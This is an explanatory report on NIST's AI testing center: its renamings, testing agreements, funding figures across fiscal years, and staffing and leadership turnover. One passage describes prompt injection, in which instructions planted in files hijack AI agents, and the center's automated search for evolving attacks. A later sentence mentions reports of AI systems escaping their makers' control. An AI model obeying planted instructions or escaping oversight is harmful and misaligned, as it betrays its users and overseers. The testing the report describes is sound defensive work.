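# The budget and staff of NIST's AI safety center, and whether it could oversee every frontier AI developer

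## What the center is and what Congress may ask it to do

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small U.S. government office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The office has had three names since the Biden administration announced it in November 2023, and "the center" here refers to it under all three. It cannot license a model, delay a release or fine a company. Some members of Congress nevertheless want a federal law that would have large AI developers send it their safety reports and would also override some existing state AI laws.

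### A testing office inside a measurement agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988. The agency works on measurement, and says that atomic clocks, computer chips and the electric power grid rely on its work. The center inherited its way of working from NIST, which, according to IEEE's *NIST*, neither regulates industries nor enforces mandatory standards. A manufacturer that follows a NIST guideline usually does so because its customers expect it or because another agency has written the guideline into a rule.

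Vice President Kamala Harris announced the center on 1 November 2023 in a speech at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit*). President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the center, first called the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), was to carry out the duties the order gave to the Commerce Department. The department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its tasks as helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing test environments for researchers. A year later the department reported a consortium of about 280 members, agreements with leading AI companies, and one completed test of a new model before its release.

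The Commerce Department set the center up by announcement, without an act of Congress, so a later secretary could rename and redirect it. Howard Lutnick did so on 3 June 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center stayed inside NIST and kept the testing work, but its priorities changed. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and speak up abroad against what the department considered unnecessary regulation of American technology. Its task list no longer included standards for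 authenticating AI-generated content.

The center's third name, CAISSI, came in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. By 12 October Reuters was using the new name in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

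The change of word can mislead a newcomer, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the federal term is much broader and includes everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set. An ordinary spam filter fits that definition. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old word until someone amends them, and the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. For now, the laws and most of the bills use "AI" where the center's recent pages use "SI", and the two mean the same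 thing.

### What the center does

Most of the center's testing starts with a signed agreement with a developer. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Under these agreements the center's staff can test a model both before and after its public release. A developer may also hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) describes. Testing such a version is more informative because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it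 for someone who gets around the safeguards.

NIST (2026) gave the fullest official account of the terms in a March 2026 briefing. Under the memoranda of understanding it described, the center gets privileged access to models before and after release, and the developer waives its terms of service so that staff can try to break the model's safeguards without violating a contract. The center shares its results with the developer in confidence. A second type of agreement gives the center access to the private benchmarks and data of outside research groups, including the evaluators METR and SecureBio, the think tank RAND and the data company Scale AI. By then, more than 290 organizations had joined through the consortium.

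Some of the center's tests are automated exams in software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning. Others concern national security and check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. For these, the center relies on expertise from elsewhere in government. It chairs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War.

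A third line of work concerns AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf by reading files, sending email and running programs. An attacker can take control of an agent by planting instructions in a document it will read. To measure how easily this happens, the center's staff built a copy of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models. A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is against an opponent who adapts, so the staff also built a system that searches for attacks automatically, keeping the ones that work best and varying them. The system measures how much effort it takes to break each model, and by this measure the center found Chinese models much more vulnerable than American ones.

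The center needs no agreement with developers to test Chinese models, many of which are free to download. It has published evaluations of models from the company DeepSeek and, more recently, an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Its public reports on foreign models are detailed, while much of what its staff learn about American models stays between the center and the developer. In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why the center had stopped making its reports on model safety public, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

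Of the center's work, writing guidelines is closest to what NIST has traditionally done. The center's drafts cover how to run automated evaluations so that others can reproduce them, how to analyze the results statistically, and how to monitor a model after release. On 24 November, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened a draft for public comment until 22 February. "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, for example in making a weapon. Partners also contribute tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that in October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's risks.

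All of this depends on developers' consent. A developer that declines to sign breaks no federal law, and one that signs can release its model regardless of the results. The administration has kept participation voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, rules out using the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge and requires them to consult NIST, among other bodies. In September, after reports of AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies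 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

### The trade under debate

Congress could change this. The clearest proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released with four colleagues on 4 June 2026. For three years, federal law would override, or preempt, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, although states could still regulate how people use and deploy them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those that the draft would "federalize". In exchange,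 a national disclosure standard would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The center would receive reports from these developers on behalf of the whole country.

Opponents think the states would be giving up too much. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Trahan's office had already argued that such standards belong at the federal level and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. That is a real concession, but attorneys general can only act on violations that someone has noticed. Someone with technical knowledge has to read a framework or risk assessment closely to see that it is vague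 or wrong. Under the present state laws, officials in several states have some reason to do this. Under a federal standard the work would shift largely to Washington, so the size of the center matters to whether the trade is a good one.

Separate bills deal with the center itself, which still has no statute of its own. In the Senate, S. 3952 would write the center into law under a title on voluntary standards. In June 2026 the House science committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would authorize the center. Bills like these would protect the center from being abolished by a simple announcement. They would not by themselves expand its work from voluntary testing to reviewing mandatory reports, and they would not fund either job.

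### How a federal office gets its money

Congress passes separate laws to decide what an agency may do and what it can spend, and different committees write them.

The yearly cycle starts with the President's budget request, which normally reaches Congress in the first months of the calendar year and covers the fiscal year beginning the following 1 October. Fiscal year 2027, for example, runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. The request contains proposed figures for each agency and the reasons for them. It indicates what the administration wants, but Congress can, and often does, ignore it.

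An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and permits spending on it, often up to a stated amount, but provides no money. Reports about AI bills often blur this, so that "Congress authorizes $50 million for the center" sounds like a grant when it only permits the spending. The House science committee writes authorizations for NIST. When it took up the center's bill, its chairman said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that it was important for the center to have adequate funding and that he looked forward to further conversation on the subject. He could promise little more, because a different committee provides the money.

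Congress funds the center through an appropriation, normally for one fiscal year. The bill that funds NIST also funds the rest of the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and NASA, so the center competes with them for money as well as with NIST's own laboratories. Congress often combines several such bills into one act, as it did for fiscal year 2012, when NIST received $750.8 million. An office as small as the center may not appear in the text of the law. The appropriations committees usually list its amount in the report they publish with the bill.

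If that report provides "not less than $10 million" for the center, NIST's director must spend at least that much and may add money from other NIST programs. If it provides "up to $10 million," the director may spend less but not more, however many models come in for testing. Such language does not normally bind an agency the way a statute does, but agencies follow it because the people who wrote it will also write next year's bill.

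When Congress has not finished its appropriations by 1 October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that lets agencies keep spending at about last year's rate. Most continuing resolutions also bar agencies from starting new activities. An office expecting a large budget increase must therefore wait for it, sometimes for months, and can hardly sign contracts or make job offers based on money that may never come. If Congress passes neither an appropriation nor a stopgap, most of the agency's work stops.

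Presidents can give an office new tasks by executive order, but they cannot fund them that way. The June 2026 order on model access includes the standard clause making its work "subject to the availability of appropriations". A disclosure law would have the same limit. Congress could pass the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act one spring, require developers to start filing that summer, and leave the center on the previous year's budget into the winter. Preemption would expire after three years, so such a delay would use up a noticeable part of the period in which the federal standard was supposed to replace the state ones.

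### A small office and a national job

The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Obernolte, a leading sponsor who wants to write the center into law and preempt the states, has said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported. A tenfold gap would be awkward for any agency, and more so for one that may soon stand in for several state governments.

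Whether a body of this size can do that job depends on what Congress means by receiving a report. A clerk can confirm that a document has arrived and that no section is missing. Judging whether a developer's safety measures are adequate takes specialists who know the field about as well as the people who wrote the report. To find out whether the report's claims are true, the center would have to run its own tests on the model. It would need enough computing power, access and time to do this for every developer the law covers, and again with each major release.

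## What the center has been given to spend

The center is allowed to spend $10 million a year, the Trump administration has requested $28 million, and Obernolte wants to authorize $100 million. Any of these sums could be reported in a headline as the center's "funding," but only the $10 million has ever been available. The table groups each fiscal year's figures by kind.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Authorized | Appropriated |
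|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Nothing; the center did not exist when the request went out | Nothing | $10 million |
| FY2025 | Close to $50 million in new money for all of NIST's AI work, including the center | Nothing | No new amount; a full-year stopgap continued FY2024 rates |
| FY2026 | No increase for any NIST program | Nothing | Up to $10 million (NIST counts $11.0 million) |
| FY2027 | $28.0 million | Nothing yet; H.R. 9363 would permit $20 million and the draft Great American AI Act $100 million | No full-year amount yet; a stopgap continues FY2026 rates to 11 December 2026 |

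Congress has never passed a law authorizing the center. It can fund an office without one, as it has done here, but it then sets the amount each year with no figure in law to compare it with.

### The first $10 million

Harris announced the center a month into FY2024, almost eight months after the Biden administration sent Congress its budget request for that year. Congress provided the center's first money, $10 million, in March 2024, when it finished the FY2024 appropriations nearly halfway through the year. The $10 million was a little over 1 percent of the $857.2 million for NIST's laboratory programs, the part of the agency's budget that pays for its AI work.

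That same month the administration requested close to $50 million in new FY2025 money for AI at NIST, part of it for the center. Congress never passed a regular FY2025 appropriation for the Commerce Department, which ran on a continuing resolution all year. NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million again, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two of the agency's budget and policy officials. The center's funding also stayed flat. FY2025 was its first full year of testing under the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Congress had set that level of funding before either company signed.

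### $55 million for NIST, $10 million for the center

The Trump administration proposed a smaller NIST budget for FY2026. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requested $831.9 million for the agency, cut $150 million from its research programs, and stated "No increases requested." It listed AI among the priorities that the remaining money would protect, but the center, which Lutnick was renaming and redirecting that same year, could expect no additional money from the request.

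Congress rejected most of these cuts, but only after a record-breaking government shutdown and several more weeks of negotiation. The two appropriations committees published a compromise on 5 January 2026. According to fedbudgetguy's bill tracker in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, the House passed it 397 to 28, the Senate passed it 82 to 15, and the president signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year.

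The center's funding appears in the joint explanatory statement, the report that the committees publish with the law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the two relevant passages. One provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and the other provides "up to $10,000,000" to expand on this work through the center.

The $55 million is a minimum for all of NIST's AI work, most of which takes place outside the center, though summaries often mistake it for the center's own funding. NIST was doing AI research, and had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, before the center existed. The $10 million is only a ceiling on the part that runs through the center, and even careful summaries tend to obscure that limit. A letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation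 (2026) and 25 other organizations kept the two sums apart but described the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, which sounds more certain than "up to".

NIST's director also has limited ability to move money to the center from elsewhere in the agency. According to Federal Budget IQ, the law requires agencies to follow the explanatory statement, submit a spending plan within 45 days and get the committees' approval before moving money from any program the statement lists. These rules protect the funding of other NIST programs as well as the center's.

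In a June 2026 NIST update, however, Gates and Szakal put the center's FY2026 funding at $11.0 million, which is $1.0 million above the ceiling. Their slides do not explain the difference. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56.0 million for all of its AI work in FY2026, also $1.0 million more than the explanatory statement's figure. NIST may have added $1.0 million to its AI total and put that money into the center. The committees' wording would allow this if their ceiling covers only the money for expanding AI work through the center and not what NIST already spent there. This is an inference, but the difference matters little because the center has either a tenth or a ninth of a proposed $100 million.

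NIST can also spend more in a year than that year's appropriation, because it can carry over unspent money. It carried $81.0 million of research money from FY2025 into FY2026. It planned to spend about $20 million more than its new appropriation on the group of programs that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology. Some of that extra money may have reached the center.

### Why NIST's total rose while its laboratories lost money

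NIST's total funding rose 60 percent in FY2026, from $1,157.0 million to $1,847.1 million, but funding for its laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the two updates by Gates and Szakal.

| | FY2024 law | FY2025 law | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
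| Industry programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarked projects | 303.0 | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks made up 96 percent of the increase in NIST's total. These are sums that members of Congress direct to particular projects by outside organizations, usually in their own states or districts. The money passes through NIST's accounts, but the agency cannot spend it on its own staff or research. The FY2026 law contained $663.2 million in earmarks, while the full-year stopgap for FY2025 contained none. Funding for repairs and upkeep of NIST's own buildings rose by $40.2 million, and funding for its laboratories fell by $13.3 million.

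Without earmarks, NIST's research programs have less money than in either of the two previous years, though the committees' summaries can easily give a different impression. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, a fact sheet from the majority, gives the figure of $1.85 billion and says it will maintain American leadership in fields such as quantum science and AI. Another of the committee's summaries credits the law with rejecting a $150 million cut to NIST's research and providing $1.25 billion to spur research advances. Congress did reject all or nearly all of the cut, but $405.3 million of the $1.25 billion consists of earmarks.

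Because NIST's laboratory budget is shrinking but includes a minimum for AI, its other research must shrink faster, as the agency's FY2027 submission shows. Between FY2025 and FY2026, the program group that contains AI grew from $154.1 million to $203.4 million, while the budget for core measurement science, the work on units and calibration for which Congress founded the agency, fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million. The center's $10 million explains little of this shift, but any large increase for the center would come out of the same total unless Congress raised it.

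### The request for $28 million

In its FY2027 request, the Trump administration proposed raising the center's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, the first increase it had sought for the center. According to Gates and Szakal, the money is meant for leading the government's testing of commercial AI systems (including for cyber, chemical and biological threats), analyzing advanced Chinese models, assessing the general state of AI progress, and helping American AI spread abroad.

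AI was the only NIST program for which the submission proposed an increase above inflation, and the entire increase was for the center. NIST's AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, while its AI work outside the center would stay at $45.0 million. The submission lists the new money as $16.1 million because it counts the other $0.9 million separately, as an adjustment for inflation. It also asked for 34 more positions, which would bring the AI program to 127.

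The same document would cut the laboratories as a whole to $729.2 million. Quantum science would lose $29.5 million, core measurement science $52.9 million and cybersecurity $4.5 million. Biotechnology would fall by about a third, from $57.4 million to $38.0 million. The biotechnology cut would leave NIST with fewer biologists to consult just as it expanded the center's testing for biological threats. But the center gets much of its help on weapons from other departments, so the loss may hurt it less than one would expect from the figures.

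Two-thirds of the proposed $993.2 million reduction, $663.2 million, comes from dropping one-time earmarks, which the president's request never includes. Another $175.0 million would come from closing the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers, and $40.2 million from cutting building repairs. The laboratories account for the remaining $114.7 million. The administration's political reason for shrinking the agency describes little of this reduction. Government Executive (2026) quoted the White House budget as attacking "wasteful spending at NIST" on school curricula that promote a "radical climate agenda".

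On 21 April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers wrote to the four House members who lead the relevant appropriations panels. The signers included the software company Workday, the safety research group FAR.AI, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge and a software trade association. They asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and the center, and argued that this would serve the administration's AI Action Plan. They named no figure, which probably made it easier for such a mixed group to sign but gave the appropriators no specific amount to consider.

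The House Appropriations Committee considered its bill three weeks later, on 13 May, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Three different totals have been reported for NIST, all of them correct, because they count different things. R&D World gave $1.3 billion, including $275 million in earmarks, and Hill Heat gave about $1 billion, without the earmarks. House Appropriations Committee Democrats gave $725 million, for research and measurement programs alone, and only this figure is much help in judging the center's prospects.

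The House offered NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, which is $118.5 million less than they had in FY2026 and slightly less than the $729.2 million the administration had requested. R&D World described the House bill as part of a pattern in which Trump requests deep cuts and Congress rejects them. That is true for NIST as a whole, since the House restored the manufacturing partnership and added earmarks, but not for the laboratories.

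NIST's comparison of the House bill with the request gives only these broad categories, with no House amount for the center. The total for the laboratories still limits how much the House could plausibly give the center. If the center received the full $28.0 million, the rest of the laboratories would have $697.4 million, about 16 percent less than in FY2026.

### The fight over authorization

While appropriators worked on FY2027, the House science committee voted 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 to approve Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from FY2027 through FY2032.

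Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the center would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed to do its job and that the sponsors would have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

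Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also supported a higher figure, but he worried about votes. He wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", and promised to work with the sponsors on the number. A fivefold increase would presumably have made the bill harder to pass outside the committee, which already liked it. The bill with the lower figure won a unanimous vote, though neither its sponsor nor Babin defended that figure.

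Meanwhile the committee added to the center's work but kept the $20 million the same. The House Science Committee record of the session lists three amendments, all passed by voice vote, that gave the center new subjects: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessing trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Another proposal, which would have added assessments of child safety, was withdrawn by its author.

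If H.R. 9363 became law in time for FY2027, it would also authorize less than the administration has already requested for that year, $20 million compared with $28.0 million. Appropriators sometimes exceed an authorized amount, but House rules let any member object when they do, and the House must then set the objection aside to keep the higher amount. A bill meant to strengthen the center could therefore give its opponents a procedural argument against the larger request.

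The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte released three weeks before the committee's vote, would authorize $100 million a year for the center and set a disclosure standard under which it would receive developers' safety reports. Obernolte had tried and failed to get the same amount into H.R. 9363, which contains no such standard, because he thought the center's other duties already required it. By his reasoning, then, the draft would give the center a much bigger job and no additional money to do it.

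Under either authorization, appropriators would still have to find the money. $100 million is nearly a seventh of what the House bill provides for NIST's laboratories in FY2027. Congress could add to the agency's total or cut deeply into research unrelated to AI. It might also let the center charge developers fees. The authorizing bills don't have to settle where the money would come from, so it is easier to authorize a large sum than to fund it.

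### What the center has in December 2026

The center has not yet received any of the larger amounts. Neither authorization bill has become law, and Congress has not finished the FY2027 appropriations. As of 5 December 2026, the center is running on stopgap funding.

The House approved the FY2027 continuing resolution unusually early, on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The president signed it the next day. It runs until 11 December on the usual terms, which hold spending at FY2026 rates and bar new activities (Nonprofit Brief, 2026, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*). The center existed in FY2026, so its ordinary work can continue, but at a rate based on a year when the committees allowed it up to $10 million.

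The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill for the Commerce Department on 12 November, six months after the House committee acted. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and mentions AI as one of several fields the money should support, but has no separate entry for the center. Any Senate amount for an office of this size would be in the explanatory statement released with the bill, and would not be binding until both chambers agreed on a final law.

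They are unlikely to agree soon. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, told reporters in November that he heard nobody talking about finishing the regular bills. He expected another continuing resolution "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March, while some Democrats would prefer February. Congress can attach exceptions to a stopgap that give particular programs more money, and the White House has sent it a list of requests. Those Trapnell described cover defense, the Golden Dome missile shield, wildfires and unspecified other priorities. If Congress agrees on nothing by 11 December, the government will have its third funding lapse of the year.

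The delay hurts the center more than the annual figures show. At NIST's figure of $11.0 million a year, the center can spend about $2.2 million between 1 October and 11 December, compared with $5.5 million under the requested budget. If a new stopgap runs to 31 March on the same terms, the center will have had about $5.5 million for the first half of the fiscal year instead of $14.0 million. Congress could still pass the full $28.0 million in the spring, but the center would then have six months to recruit people, sign contracts for computing power and spend about $22.5 million, twice its current annual budget.

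## Who has worked there and who has left

An estimated 30 people, give or take ten, worked at the center in mid-2026. NIST publishes no regular count of the center's staff. The center seems to have stayed roughly the same size since early 2025, despite that year's federal job cuts. Its leadership has been much less stable. The first director left in February 2025. In 2026 one director lasted a few days and the next about three months, and the head of NIST has filled in since July.

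### Counting the staff

The center had no director for its first three months. In February 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide, as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. In a statement published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff, called Kelly "a driving force" behind Biden's executive order on AI. In April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo added five more leaders. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, became head of AI safety. Adam Russell became chief vision officer, Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, Rob Reich senior advisor, and Mark Latonero head of international engagement. The center had at least seven people that spring, and it may have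 had other staff, since Raimondo was naming only its leadership team.

A news report on Kelly's departure, reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *U.S. AI Safety Institute director leaves role* (2025), put the institute's whole staff at "more than two dozen staffers", in offices in Washington and San Francisco. The reporter did not name a source for the number.

The center's staff size in 2026 can be estimated from its budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the center's cost per employee. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover NIST's internal running costs, which gives about $350,000 for each technical employee. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then 10 percent of the new total for outside contracts and 8 percent of that same total for computing power. On these assumptions, each employee accounts for about $454,000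 of the budget.

IFP put the center's FY2026 funding at about $15 million. This is more than its appropriation because the center received a $10 million loan over FY2025 and FY2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. At $454,000 per person, $15 million pays for 33 people.

NIST's FY2027 request for 34 positions and $16.1 million for the center provides a separate check. If all the positions were also for the center, NIST expected to spend about $474,000 on each, and at that rate $15 million would pay for 32 people.

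Lower salaries would raise these numbers. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research post at the center in December 2025 with a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. If the average employee earned the middle of that range, $15 million would cover about 41 people. If none of the loan were spent on staff, the remaining $10 million would cover about 22 people at IFP's rate. These figures exclude guest researchers and staff temporarily assigned from other agencies.

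| Date | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | At least 2 | Leaders named by the Commerce Department |
| April 2024 | At least 7 | Leaders named by the Commerce Department |
| February 2025 | More than 24 | Press report, source of the number not given |
| Mid-2026 | About 30 (estimate, range 20 to 40) | FY2026 money, including the loan, divided by cost per employee |
| From October 2026 | Money for 22 to 30 (estimate) | Same calculation with $10 million to $11 million and no loan |

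The last row is lower because the loan covered only FY2025 and FY2026. Unless NIST spent the loan more slowly than planned or found other money to replace it, the center began FY2027 able to pay fewer people than the year before, even though its appropriation had not changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute had more than three times as many staff as the center in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article gives neither headcount, but if the center had 30 people, the institute would have had more than 90.

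### The cuts of 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after Trump took office. She announced her departure on LinkedIn, Dastin reported for Reuters. Trump had already rescinded the Biden order she had worked on. Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, said she had "built a startup that got things done within the bureaucracy". The center's staff did not attend the AI summit that world leaders held in Paris the following week.

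Two weeks after Kelly left, many people at NIST were expecting to lose their jobs. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported on 19 February that the agency was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. The plan would have removed 57 percent of the staff who worked on manufacturing incentives under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes the American semiconductor industry, and 67 percent of the CHIPS staff who worked on research and development. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar total the same day, "as many as roughly 500". Some employees had already heard from their managers that they would be dismissed, but some of Bloomberg's sources said there was no final decision on the scope of the cuts.

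The plan covered probationary employees, who have fewer protections against dismissal than other federal workers. They are typically in their first year or two in a job, and they include people who were recently promoted. An old agency has relatively few of them. NIST had roughly 3,400 employees, according to Fortune (2025), so the 497 on the list made up about 15 percent. The center was only fifteen months old. Some of its staff may have finished their probation in older jobs at NIST, but anyone who had joined the government to work at the center was still in their first year or two. The plan could therefore have removed most of the center's staff without anyone in the administration singling it out.

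That helps explain why reporters so quickly treated the center as finished. Axios wrote on 19 February that the cuts meant it "is gutted", and Fortune wrote the next day that it seemed "effectively done for". *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier 2025), published on the policy site Lawfare on 21 February, is about planned layoffs and the harm they would do, though at least one later summary cites it for an "exodus" of staff. None of the three articles is evidence that anyone at the center had been dismissed.

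On Monday, 3 March, the Commerce Department actually fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, about a seventh of the number on the list. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) and Axios (2025) both attributed the figure to unnamed sources and linked 42 of the 73 to the CHIPS Act. Axios placed the 42 in the CHIPS offices and added that no technical staff had lost their jobs. Nextgov wrote that NIST had hired them under provisions of the act that let it recruit experts in critical technologies, a description that could also fit people who never worked on chips. The Axios version seems more likely, because one of the people dismissed told GovExec that two-thirds of the CHIPS for America staff had been fired.

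That share may be too high. SiliconANGLE's *Trump administration reportedly fires dozens of staffers from CHIPS Act office* (2025) cites a Reuters report that 60 of the 140 people in the office that oversees CHIPS financing, or 43 percent, had left within a week. Sixty is still more than the 42 dismissals, so some of the 60 probably resigned or left before that Monday.

The firings came shortly after a federal court in California ruled that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, could not order other agencies to fire people. The employee who spoke to GovExec complained that NIST "apparently doesn't believe the court order applies to it". Other agencies, including the National Science Foundation, had begun to take people back.

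Neither Nextgov nor Axios identified anyone at the center among the 73. If Axios was right about technical staff, the center's testers all kept their jobs. The remaining 31 people, whom neither outlet placed in a particular office, might include some of the center's administrative staff, but there is no report of that. The 497 planned cuts and the 73 actual ones were for all of NIST, while the center had only about two dozen staff.

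The people who chose to leave are harder to count. A June list of leadership changes from NIST (2025) includes six acting officials, among them the chief financial officer, the chief counsel and the head of the Standards Coordination Office. An acting title shows that a post has no permanent holder, but not whether the last one resigned, retired or moved to another job. Of the center's original leaders, Christiano was still head of AI safety in mid-2026, according to Transformer. Andrew Kane held Campbell's old post of chief of staff by March 2026, when he represented the center at a NIST briefing. The Associated Press reported on ABC News in November 2026 that the center "has experienced departures", without saying how many or when.

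Replacing people also became harder. In late February 2025 the White House told agencies to plan to hire no more than one person for every four who left, the American Institute of Physics reported. Each plan covered a whole agency, so its head could in principle let one office grow while others shrank.

### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported in the Daily Signal on 23 April that the department had chosen Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. In the article, a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and explained only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

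Other reporters heard that the decision came from the White House. The Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to a summary by MeriTalk. Transformer wrote that the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. Mitchell noted that the National Security Agency was nevertheless reported to be using Anthropic's new model, Mythos Preview.

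The accounts also disagree about whether Burns ever held the job. The Associated Press wrote that the director was "hired and then fired within days", while the Commerce Department's version suggests that he never quite started. Both may be true, since a federal employee in his first week is normally still being onboarded. An early version of Mitchell's story said that Burns would leave the center, and the Daily Signal later changed it. Either way, the center lost a director who had recently worked at two of the companies whose models it tests.

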